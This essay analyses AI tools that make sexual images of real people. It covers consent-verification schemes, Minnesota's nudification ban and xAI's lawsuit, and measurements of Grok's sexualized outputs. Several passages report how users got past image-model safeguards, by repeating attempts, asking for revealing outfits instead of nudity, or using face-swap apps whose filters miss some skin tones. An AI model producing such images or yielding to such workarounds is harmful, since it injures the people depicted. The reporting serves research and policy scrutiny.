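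Sex workers' groups joined the American Civil Liberties Union in asking the FTC to investigate Mastercard. The ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) called the policy an unfair business practice that harms sex workers "with no demonstrable benefit". That is an advocate's judgment, and the FTC's own case against Aylo suggests that pressure from card networks can change a company's behavior. The agency alleged that Aylo began trying to police its sites only in 2020, when card companies threatened large fines. But this doesn't establish that the 2021 rules stopped many non-consensual videos or that their benefits outweighed the income performers lost.

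Aylo says that since 2024 Pornhub has required proof of consent from everyone shown, in addition to checking uploaders. A spokesperson told 404 Media that all the substantive requirements in the settlement were already in place or in progress. Under the order, studios only have to certify that they hold the documents, but each year Aylo must ask every studio for the paperwork behind a random 1% of its videos, or twenty videos if that is more. According to the Utah Attorney General, an independent auditor will also examine Aylo's compliance every two years for ten years, which may eventually provide better evidence about failures.

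Video generation companies have tried letting people license their own likeness instead. OpenAI's Sora app, launched in 2025 and since scrapped, let users record their face and voice, choose who else could put them in videos, and later revoke that permission. Because people enrolled before anyone could depict them, the company never had to find them to ask for consent. But they consented to the use of their likeness, not to each video, so a user who gave friends permission accepted in advance anything those friends made within the app's rules. Those rules excluded sexual content, so Sora offers little evidence about how such a licence would work for intimate images.

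| Scheme | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| § 2257 records | Each performer's identity and age | Ignores consent; many of Aylo's partners lacked the records |
| Uploader's statement, as on Aylo's sites in 2015 | Nothing beyond the uploader's word | A former partner can lie |
| Card-network rules since 2021 | Identity, age and documented consent of everyone shown | The uploader may be the one who collects the proof |
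| Aylo order, 2025 | Identity, age and consent, partly from the person shown | One approval covers later videos from the same uploader; studios certify themselves |
| Likeness licence, as in Sora | The enrolled person's face and voice, and who may use them | Permission is broader than any one video |

### How accurate the check must be

None of these schemes has a published error rate that an image provider could use, so the numbers here are again invented. In the earlier group of 1,000 people, 800 lack the depicted person's consent. Suppose all 1,000 apply, and the check wrongly passes 2% of the 800 (16 people) and correctly passes 70% of the 200 honest applicants (140 people). If each person who passes makes one image, 16 of the 156 images, or about 10%, are non-consensual.

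The check approves 8.75 honest applicants for each dishonest one, so about 10% of approved applicants are dishonest, compared with 79% when the system only asks the user. That is below the 17% threshold that applies if the harm is five times the benefit, but above the 2% threshold that applies if it is fifty times the benefit. By this calculation, the exception is justified only if the harm is less than 8.75 times the benefit.

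A provider with the 2% threshold can work out how accurate its check would need to be. If f is the share of dishonest applicants who pass, then

800f / (800f + 140) < 1/51, which gives f < 0.35%.

Fewer than three of the 800 may get through. Admitting every honest applicant would relax the limit only to 0.5%.

Requiring documents would also change who applies. A man who wants a nude image of a colleague may be unwilling to give his name. If only half of the applicants lacked consent, 2.8% of the images allowed by the same check would be non-consensual, and if only a fifth did, 0.7% would be. An imperfect check could therefore meet the stricter threshold if it deterred many more dishonest people than honest ones, though honest people also have reasons to be put off.

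Repeated attempts, however, can raise the share of non-consensual images. The 2% has to be each dishonest applicant's chance of ever passing. If it were the chance on each attempt, and attempts were independent, 18% of the 800, or about 146 people, would pass within ten tries. Even if all 200 honest applicants also passed, 42% of the images would be non-consensual.

Better face matching also doesn't stop people from being pressured into consenting. Suppose the software made no mistakes and approved only the 140 applicants whose partners or models had completed every step. If three of those women had agreed because someone threatened them, just over 2% of the images would already be non-consensual.

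### The danger of keeping records

A leak of the records this check creates would be dangerous even if everyone in them had enrolled willingly. It could expose a man's sexuality to his family, and people can't replace their faces the way they can replace a stolen password.

Aylo's record on protecting identity documents is not reassuring. It told performers that a separate company would collect and secure their documents, which seems like an obvious safeguard. According to the FTC's complaint, however, Aylo obtained the documents from that company and kept them indefinitely, without encrypting them or putting them behind a firewall. The FTC also alleged that employees could freely email them to one another.

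The same calculation can include the privacy risk. If the benefit of one lawful image is one unit and the harm of a non-consensual image is 5 units, the 140 consensual images and 16 non-consensual ones leave a net gain of 60 units. But the people depicted in all 200 honest cases hand over their documents, including the 60 whom the check rejects, so the gain is 0.3 units per person. If a leak would hurt each of them as much as a non-consensual image, a 6% chance of one leak exposing them all would cancel the gain.

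A provider can reduce this risk by storing less. An identity service could confirm that an adult with a matching face had agreed without passing on her name, and Lohninger recommends pseudonyms or this kind of selective disclosure for the EU wallets. But the provider still needs some record, because if a woman later says she never agreed, it must have evidence that ties her to that particular image. Under the EU regulation, services built for intimate imagery are also expected to be able to demonstrate consent. The provider could keep the agreement and leave the identity documents with the identity service, so that a thief would have to break into both. Aylo's case suggests that somebody should check whether the two collections are kept separate.

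A woman who never registers gives the provider nothing, and she keeps the same protection in principle because refusal remains the default. Requiring people to register their faces to keep them out of sexual images would be much worse.

### When the user is the person in the picture

The check is simplest when the user wants a picture of herself. The provider photographs her during the session and edits only that photograph, so it doesn't have to match an uploaded picture or guess when it was taken. Her request is consent to a specific image at the time she wants it. If she changes her mind, she can delete the only copy, unless she has shared it or the provider has kept one. A man who has copied a colleague's portrait can't pass the check because she isn't there to be photographed.

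Checking a user's live face against an identity document can still fail. A man may produce a convincing fake of a woman's live face. A seventeen-year-old may borrow her older sister's document and pass because they look alike, so a cautious provider might admit only people who look well over eighteen. If the provider accepts uploaded photographs, a matching face doesn't prove that the rest of the picture shows the same person. A user could paste her own face onto a friend's beach photograph, and the model would then undress the friend's body.

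The check also wouldn't prevent coercion, because a blackmailer could order his victim to complete it and send him the images. He could also order her to photograph herself, so the image model adds less to his power than it seems to, but it would let him get explicit pictures from a victim who had refused to undress.

The check may reject honest people who have the best reasons to use it. A transgender man's passport may show an old name and a face he no longer has. Facial surgery could prevent a match, and someone with limited movement may be unable to turn their head for the camera. A provider would need human reviewers for such cases, so a stranger would see the documents and perhaps the picture.

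Even so, an exception that only let people make sexual images of themselves would meet much of the legitimate demand. It would serve performers, patients, and people curious about their own bodies. A woman whose partner wants a picture of her could make it herself and look at it before deciding whether to send it.

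## Minnesota's ban without a consent exception, and the challenge to it

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 forbids companies to offer tools that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people. The law, House File 1606 (section 325E.91 of the state's statutes), has no exception for people who consent, so a company could break it even with a consent check that never made a mistake. In effect, the law requires companies to refuse all such images. xAI, which built Grok, sued a few days before the law took effect, and a federal appeals court has since paused enforcement while the case continues.

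### What the law covers

According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the law applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or software and lets users "nudify" images with it. An image counts as nudified if it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, and if it is realistic enough to convince a reasonable viewer that this part of the body is the depicted person's own.

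Legislators borrowed the definition of "intimate part" from the state's criminal law on sexual assault, which uses it to specify where one person may not touch another. *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the definition as covering "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". That list makes sense for touching, but it covers many pictures that aren't nude. Running shorts can show the inner thigh, and the definition doesn't limit "breast" to women. The EU ban, by contrast, excludes partial nudity that leaves the intimate parts covered.

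The law exempts tools that require a "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by the user. The state's example is someone who alters a photograph by hand in Photoshop. Photoshop now also includes tools that generate images from a typed instruction, which makes the limits of the exemption less clear.

The law penalizes the company that provides the tool, not the user who asked for the image. Penalties run up to $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Victims can also sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). xAI describes this as strict liability. Unlike the EU regulation, Minnesota's law makes no allowance for good safeguards that a user defeats.

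| Image made with an automatic tool | Does HF 1606 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A clothed portrait turned into a realistic nude, with the person's signed consent | Yes |
| The same picture, made by the person it shows and never shared | Yes |
| A nude photograph given a new background | No, because the original already showed the intimate parts |
| A crude nude cartoon of a politician | No, because it is not realistic |
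| A fully clothed man shown in swimming briefs | Yes, according to the state |

### What legislators heard

The bill passed the House by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May. The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, describes the evidence behind the bill. Representative Jessica Hanson, the bill's chief author, told a House committee in February that nearly every app store offered such apps and that legislators were "already arriving too late".

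Three women then testified that one man they had known and trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. One was six months pregnant when she found out, and stopped going to work because she didn't know where the pictures were. Another missed two months of work, spent her savings and went into debt while she recovered and helped find the other women. A third learned that the man had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account.

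None of the three had consented, so their testimony supports a ban on non-consensual images but gives no reason to ban consensual ones too. The state's lawyers nevertheless defend the lack of a consent exception as deliberate. They argue that the vast majority of nudified images are non-consensual and that the injury occurs when the software makes the image, so the law has to stop the software.

This is close to the threshold argument for refusing every request, which rests on a high probability that consent is absent and a harm that nobody can undo. The evidence for that probability is thin. RAINN, an organisation that runs a national sexual assault hotline, told legislators that 96% of manipulated images in 2023 were non-consensual and sexually explicit. That figure presumably covers only images that researchers could find, which would exclude a picture that a couple made and kept to themselves.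 RAINN also cited a study in which fewer than half of the "nudify" apps asked about consent. This reflects badly on the apps, but it doesn't show how many of their users had consent.

### What xAI objects to

xAI filed its 38-page complaint on 27 July. According to Fortune (2026), the company does not contest the state's interest in banning the distribution of AI-made nudes of real people without their consent. Its objection, under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, is to everything else the law forbids.

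xAI argues that the ban covers images of consenting adults, including images people request of themselves, and images that the user never shows to anyone. It objects that the law covers pictures without nudity and makes no allowance for political, artistic, medical or other value. Its examples include a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman, and pictures of politicians in a reflecting pool and a boxing ring. It also complains that the law punishes providers that prohibit nudification and enforce the prohibition. xAI's own acceptable use policy forbids "nudifying real persons".

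xAI points to Minnesota's existing deepfake statute and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act as less restrictive alternatives. Both would leave people free to make an image and keep it.

Much of this depends on the overbreadth doctrine. Normally, someone who challenges a law has to show that it is unconstitutional as applied to them. But in free-speech cases, a court may strike down a whole law if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the speech it may legitimately forbid. Courts allow this because many people would rather keep quiet than risk a penalty, so the law would suppress lawful speech without anyone challenging it.

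xAI's most helpful precedent is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the 2002 decision on synthetic child sexual abuse material. The federal government had defended its ban on wholly computer-made images partly by arguing that, if such images were legal, defendants could claim that real photographs were synthetic, and prosecutors would struggle to prove otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, saying that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

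That directly rejects a prophylactic rule. If Minnesota's lawyers argued that the state must ban both consensual and non-consensual nudes because they look identical, *Ashcroft* would be the obvious reply. But the images in *Ashcroft* did not show real people. The Court left in place a separate provision, which the challengers had not contested, on pictures altered to sexualize identifiable children, and remarked that such pictures affect the interests of real children. Every image that HF 1606 covers shows an identifiable person. *Ashcroft* gives xAI little help when that person is an adult who never agreed, but it applies with much more force when she did, because the state can no longer point to an injury to her.

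### Minnesota's defence

The state first argues that xAI is the wrong party to bring the case. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, any free-speech interest belongs to users who want to make the images, and xAI's interests are opposed to those of the users it claims to speak for, because it forbids them to make the images and has sued some of them for doing so. This argument is strongest if xAI's policy has no exception for consent. If xAI forbids only non-consensual images, as it told the court, it shares an interest with the couples whose images the law blocks.

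The state also argues that the law regulates conduct rather than speech, because it governs whether a tool may have a certain feature. Its lawyers cite a court that compared software for breaking copyright protection to lock picks, whose sale expresses nothing even if the buyer uses them to break into a bookshop.

The classification determines what the state must show to defend the law. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state normally has to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. If the law is content-neutral, intermediate scrutiny applies, and the state needs a substantial interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

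The lock-pick comparison is weak here because Grok makes the picture, whereas a lock pick produces no text or image. The same software may lawfully put a woman on a mountain or in an evening dress, so whether an output violates the law depends only on what the picture shows. Minnesota replies that the law is still neutral because it targets the harm of nudification and treats politicians and pop stars alike. That would rule out bias against a political viewpoint, but a law can restrict a subject without favouring any side of it.

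#### Consent

The state answers that the law removes only one way of making consensual images. A woman who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one, and so can her partner with her permission. The state compares this to a copyright case in which the challengers imagined a teacher who wanted to break the lock on a DVD to show extracts in class. The court rejected the example because the teacher could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button.

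For many couples this is a fair answer. It doesn't help a patient considering chest surgery who wants to see how their body might look afterward, or a woman who wants an erotic picture of herself without undressing in front of a camera. By the same reasoning, a state could ban photography because people can paint. Courts consider whether a law leaves other ways to communicate, but under strict scrutiny that alone would not be enough to uphold it.

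#### Satire and swimwear

Minnesota argues that the law automatically exempts parody because it covers only images realistic enough to convince a reasonable person, and nobody could reasonably take a parody as fact. The state called this an implicit exemption in its earlier brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026).

However, the law's test is whether the body looks like the person's own, while parody depends on whether the picture as a whole makes a factual claim. The *South Park* video of a naked Donald Trump makes no such claim, but his body in it might look entirely real. The state could answer that viewers who get the joke also know the body is fake. But if that knowledge exempts an image, an abuser could escape the law by labelling his picture as AI-made. A user who orders a nude of a colleague always knows that the body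 is invented. If a court ignored such context so that the law covered the abuser, the law would also cover realistic satire.

The state seems to recognize the problem, because it says the image of the shirtless strongman is acceptable if somebody makes it without an automatic tool, for example in Photoshop, where people could more easily identify it as fake. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that satire is exempt whatever the tool.

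The state defends the law's coverage of images without nudity by saying that it protects a person's choice about what to show the world. A competitive swimmer has chosen to appear in a Speedo, but a man photographed fully clothed has not, and the law applies if software puts him in one. This account of the wrong is coherent, and it would cover the bikini edits that users requested from Grok. It is also an argument from consent, because it depends on what the person chose to show. Yet the law still forbids the picture when a man asks Grok to put him in a Speedo, though he has made that choice as clearly as the swimmer.

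#### How much lawful speech the ban catches

Minnesota's best argument is probably procedural. A company that challenges a whole statute before anyone has enforced it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. The Supreme Court emphasised this burden in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media. xAI reported that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that 244 arrests had followed. It gave no comparable count of lawful images the ban would stop.

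Those numbers show a serious problem, but they concern children. Sexual images of children would remain illegal under a law with an exception for consenting adults, so the numbers don't help the state justify leaving that exception out.

Nobody has counted the lawful images either, and the result depends heavily on which ones are included. In the invented group of 1,000 people who request a nude, 200 have consent, so the law would block one lawful image for every four unlawful ones. Overbreadth doctrine sets no percentage at which that becomes too many. If "intimate part", a term borrowed from the assault law, includes a man's bare chest or an inner thigh, the ban would also cover ordinary edits to holiday photos, which could outnumber the nudes. A narrow reading of the term might therefore help the ban survive more than any argument the state can make about consent. Minnesota has suggested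 that the federal court ask the state's Supreme Court what the term means.

The state also rejects xAI's alternatives. Laws on distribution help only after someone has found the image, and criminal charges require an offender the police can identify. According to RAINN's submission, more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office compares relying on such laws to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. These limits are a good reason to act against the creation of images and the tools used for it, but they don't show that a law against tools couldn't exempt a provider that had properly verified consent.

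### What the courts have decided

Judge Donovan Frank of the federal district court in Minnesota has ruled twice, neither time on free speech grounds. xAI asked for emergency relief on 29 July, nearly three months after the governor signed the law. *Order* (Frank, 2026), a two-page decision issued on 31 July, denied a temporary restraining order because the delay suggested "that harm is not immediate".

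On 18 August, the US Justice Department filed a statement arguing that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Constantin notes that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law. The next day, the state asked the court to dismiss the whole case.

On 4 September Frank denied a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement against xAI during the lawsuit. He again gave heavy weight to xAI's delay, writing that the company would have acted sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not discuss whether xAI's constitutional claims were likely to succeed, and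 MLex (2026) quotes him leaving the merits for later.

His focus on delay had recent support, although xAI had waited less than three months. In February, the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court above him, had refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

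xAI appealed at once, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the appeal proceeds, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny, which credits CBS Minnesota for that detail. Appeals courts usually consider a party's chances of success before they grant such a pause, so the judges may have thought xAI had a serious case. They may equally have disagreed with Frank about the delay. No later ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026, and no court has yet decided whether HF 1606 is constitutional.

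### A state's ban and a company's refusal

If Minnesota eventually loses, image companies can still refuse to make any sexual image of a real person. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a user whom Grok turns away has no free-speech claim against the company that runs it. The company may even have a free-speech right to refuse. In *moody v. netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Barthold describe how the Supreme Court compared a platform's moderation to a newspaper editor's choices about what to publish.

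That protection depends on whether the company is engaged in expression, which Minnesota denies in xAI's case. If running an image generator is only supplying a tool, a company has a weaker constitutional defence against a state that bans its images or orders it to stop refusing them. A legislature that thought large providers too prudish could then try to make them serve consenting adults. Providers that favour categorical refusal should therefore be wary of the state's argument, even if they support the law.

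There are good reasons to hold a state to a stricter standard than a company. A state's ban applies to every provider and is enforced with penalties, while a company that refuses only withholds its own work and leaves the user free to try another. The case for refusing everything assumes that refusing some lawful images is a less serious error than producing harmful ones. A company may make that tradeoff in its own product, but *Ashcroft* suggests that a legislature generally may not impose it on everyone, at least where it would suppress a substantial amount of lawful speech.

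Someone can therefore consistently want companies to refuse to make these images and still oppose the statute. Masnick and Gellis take roughly this view in *strict scrutiny*, another Techdirt collection. They think people should shun nudification apps and those who use them to sexualize others, but they call Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad".

### When liability is the reason for refusing

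The distinction is less clear when a company refuses because a law makes anything else too risky. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines, according to MPR News (2026). eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that the company had changed Grok's image tools in the state by the time the judge considered the injunction. A user in Minneapolis would have seen a private company decline a request, although the legislature had made the decision.

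The size of the penalty explains why a company would block more than the law requires. Suppose one edited image earns a provider ten cents. With a penalty of $500,000 per violation, the expected penalty exceeds the income once more than one image in five million breaks the law. The state wouldn't discover every violation or always impose the maximum, but even if the real risk were a thousand times smaller, the provider would break even at one violation in 5,000 images. It would have good reason to refuse beach photographs, medical pictures and anything else its filter might misclassify.

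The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books, even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court struck the rule down, reasoning that a bookseller who faced prison for an unread book would sell only the books he had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books along with the obscene ones. The Court regarded this self-censorship as the state's doing, even though private booksellers carried it out.

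HF 1606 imposes civil penalties, so *Smith* doesn't settle the case. Minnesota also has an argument that Los Angeles lacked. It says xAI can selectively disable the nudification feature and plainly knows how to identify illegal uses, given how many it has reported. A provider can inspect every picture before releasing it, which no bookseller could do with every book. That argument holds for what a picture shows but not for consent, which inspection can't reveal.

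Many laws influence what companies sell, so not every cautious product decision is censorship. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the company would do without the law. Adobe bans explicit nudity everywhere, so its refusals in Minnesota are probably its own choice. A company that wanted to serve verified performers, and held back only because of HF 1606, would be carrying out the state's policy. xAI is harder to classify because it restricted Grok's images of real people in January, before the bill passed, but was already under pressure over the images Grok had produced.

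Adding a consent exception to HF 1606 would remove xAI's strongest constitutional objection but might change little for users. If liability remained strict, a provider would still owe up to $500,000 whenever somebody lied about consent or got past its identity check, so most providers would keep refusing everyone. If the law instead punished only providers that knew consent was missing, a provider could avoid nearly all liability by never asking. To give providers a real choice, legislators would have to protect those that take reasonable care to verify consent and decide how many false approvals reasonable care allows.

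## What refusal prevents, what it misses and what it blocks by mistake

Whether a provider should refuse to make sexual images of real people depends partly on how often the people shown have consented and on what users do after a refusal. Much of the evidence comes from Grok, which for several weeks generated undressed images of strangers and posted them publicly on X, before the company tightened its rules in January 2026.

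### Grok before and after the January restriction

In August 2025 xAI gave Grok's own website a "Spicy Mode" that allowed nudity. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that requests to undress people increased through December on X, where users can tag Grok in a reply to somebody else's post. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

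AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people were women. Most of that week came before Musk's post, so revealing pictures already made up about half of Grok's output on X when far fewer people were using it. The 53% figure is based only on what the pictures show, so it would include a beach photograph edited in some other way, or a picture that the person shown had asked for.

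Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to classify the images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated more than three million sexualized images from a random sample of 20,000, but it also counted men, children and anyone in swimwear. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

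Around 9 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X would block newly generated pictures of this kind only where they were illegal.

AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The announced block came too late to explain much of that fall. The charge for access may have contributed more, or the company may have changed the filters before announcing it.

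Fontana and colleagues made the most careful later measurement. They used ten research accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March, and collected about two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available for 50,041. A model screened these and flagged 2,643. One person reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526 in which a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied.

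| Measurement | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
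| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations with an explicit request for an intimate image that Grok fulfilled | 3.05% |

The two estimates of abuse among Grok's images, half before the restriction and 3% after it, use definitions too different to show how much the restriction reduced abuse. Fontana and colleagues, who reported the 3%, have no figures from before the restriction. They also left out conversations in which Grok made no picture, so their 3% isn't the rate at which the safeguards fail, which depends on how many similar requests Grok refused.

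Other reports show that many sexualized images still got through. Conger and colleagues found that in late January Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis on X but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restriction did not apply to its separate app and website. Reuters then had nine reporters try dozens of prompts, and the results suggested that the basic pattern of abuse remained, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). In April an NBC News review found that Grok was still making sexualized images and short videos of real people without their consent (NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Under Fire*). In June the platform was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

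These reports show that the restriction let some prohibited images through, but not how many. Reporters who look for failures will find some in almost any system, and a picture hosted on a site in June may have been made before the restriction. The episode is also a poor test of categorical refusal, because for months the stricter rule applied to edits on X while the same company's app allowed far more.

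X's logs would settle most of this, since they record refused requests as well as fulfilled ones. Fontana and colleagues applied for access under the EU's Digital Services Act, and X declined. Lawsuits may force X to release some of the records. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies in November, alleging that they deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a similar allegation about the adult setting. If internal records support these claims, the surge would have happened at a company that hardly tried to refuse, so it would be weak evidence of what a serious attempt can achieve.

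### How many requests lack consent

In 1,469 (96%) of the 1,526 requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, users referred to the person in the picture as somebody else, and in the other 57 they presented themselves as that person. The wording is only a rough guide to consent, since some users lie about who they are and a husband can write "her" about a wife who has agreed to the request. But AI Forensics found that 95% of the mentions of Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts, which is consistent with most users editing pictures of people who had no part in the request.

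The pattern is similar on an anonymous forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, read the titles and text of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's board for adult requests and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic non-consensual images. Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. The other 13.9% include requests for leaked photographs, so they can't be counted as evidence of consent.

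Both samples come from places where strangers can see the requests. A couple who want an erotic picture for themselves have little reason to ask for it in a public thread, and a woman exploring how she might look after surgery has even less. The share of non-consensual requests is therefore probably lower in private apps, though nobody outside the companies knows how much lower. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok's separate image tool and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It didn't report how much of this content showed real people or how many of them had agreed.

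Refusal could still be right if a smaller share of private requests lacked consent. If the share were only 20%, refusing all private requests would be right whenever the harm of a non-consensual image was more than four times the benefit of a lawful one. At 5%, the harm would have to be more than nineteen times the benefit. The case for allowing unverified requests therefore depends on private users behaving far better than public ones, and on a fairly low estimate of the harm.

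A provider could narrow the range by offering a random sample of users who request a nude the chance to prove, with a live picture of their own face, that they are the person shown. The share who passed would be a minimum estimate of the share of honest requests, since some honest users would refuse to be photographed. Finding out how many partners and models had agreed to such images would be harder, because somebody would have to ask them.

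### What gets past a refusal

A harmful image can get through because the rule doesn't cover it. In the requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 42% of users asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity, while 54% asked for a sexualized outfit (some asked for both). A company that blocked only nudity would have allowed many of the outfit requests. AI Forensics gives the example of a picture altered to remove a Muslim woman's hijab. She may experience this as a violation, but a rule about sexual imagery would probably allow it, and a nudity filter wouldn't block it.

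Filters also miss images the rule covers, and they do so more often for some people than for others. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested 155 phone apps that put one person's face on another person's body. They tried each app with four pairs of AI-made pictures, each including a nude body, that showed a light-skinned man, a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman. Sixteen apps blocked some pairs but not others. Of these, twelve blocked the light-skinned woman, eight blocked the dark-skinned man, and half let through only pairs showing a dark-skinned person.

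The test used one pair of pictures for each combination, so an oddity in a single photograph could explain part of that pattern. But Daffalla and colleagues cite earlier research in which nudity detectors also performed differently depending on sex and skin tone. Judging by the headline of Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026), Grok had a cruder version of the same problem after January. Even if a company's rule covers everyone, the software that enforces it can protect some people much less than others.

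Persistent users are a problem for filters, as they are for consent checks. OpenAI's low failure rates are for single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The 1,526 confirmed cases on X involved 839 users, and the nine most active users were responsible for a fifth of the cases. If X had suspended every user after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented up to 687 of the images in the sample, or 45%, provided that nobody came back with a new account. The real share could be higher, because the researchers collected only some of each user's conversations and many apparent first-time offenders may have done it before. Suspending users this way doesn't require a better filter, or any knowledge of consent beyond the cases a reviewer has already confirmed.

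### Where refused users go

A user refused by an image model can easily find an app that will put a face on a nude body. Daffalla and colleagues searched the Apple and Google stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. They dropped those that couldn't combine two pictures of the user's choice, no longer worked or had disappeared from the stores. That left 155 apps, of which 109 (70%) completed all four swaps and only 30 refused every one. The researchers supplied the nude body themselves, so the audit shows that most of the apps don't block nudity, but not that they can generate a naked body from a clothed photograph.

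None of the apps described itself as a nudification tool in its store listing, so the stores can't find them by reading descriptions. Store rules may still make a difference. Daffalla and colleagues point out that Google requires apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, while Apple has no specific rule of that kind. In testing, 80% of the iPhone apps completed every swap, compared with 59% of the Android apps.

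Other services exist only to undress people in images. Ten of the leading nudification websites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Mai and colleagues cite a much higher figure, 40 million monthly visitors, but the two counts cover different things and so don't show a trend. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes affiliate programmes that pay outsiders a commission for sending visitors to the sites. Meta also ran at least 11,000 advertisements for such tools in a single year, and these advertisements reached millions of users before the company removed most of them (Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*).

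Removing the tools has had limited success. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that investigators found more than 100 nudification apps in the Apple and Google stores in January 2026, and that each company removed more than two dozen after the investigators asked about them.

Open-weight models are the hardest to measure, because the developer can't see what people do with a model after downloading it. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 modified versions on public hosting sites that could produce non-consensual images of particular people. Download counts are a weak substitute for usage, since one person may never run a downloaded model while another makes thousands of pictures with it. Some hosts have their own rules. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes how Civitai, a marketplace where users can post paid requests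 for models and images, puts a notice on some requests for a real person's likeness that the results must be suitable for work. Such notices may not achieve much, since several face-swap apps displayed warnings against explicit material and still produced it.

All these figures measure people's opportunity to go elsewhere, not how many do so after being refused. The closest study, by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, examined what happened after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes, then one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down a week later.

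The researchers followed three other sites until the end of September. They used a method called synthetic control to predict each site's activity without the events, based on a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections that had tracked the deepfake section beforehand. The deepfake section on one site received 737 more posts a week than predicted, a section for AI-generated images on another received 103 more, and 4chan's request board received about 3,300 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events moved activity rather than suppressing it.

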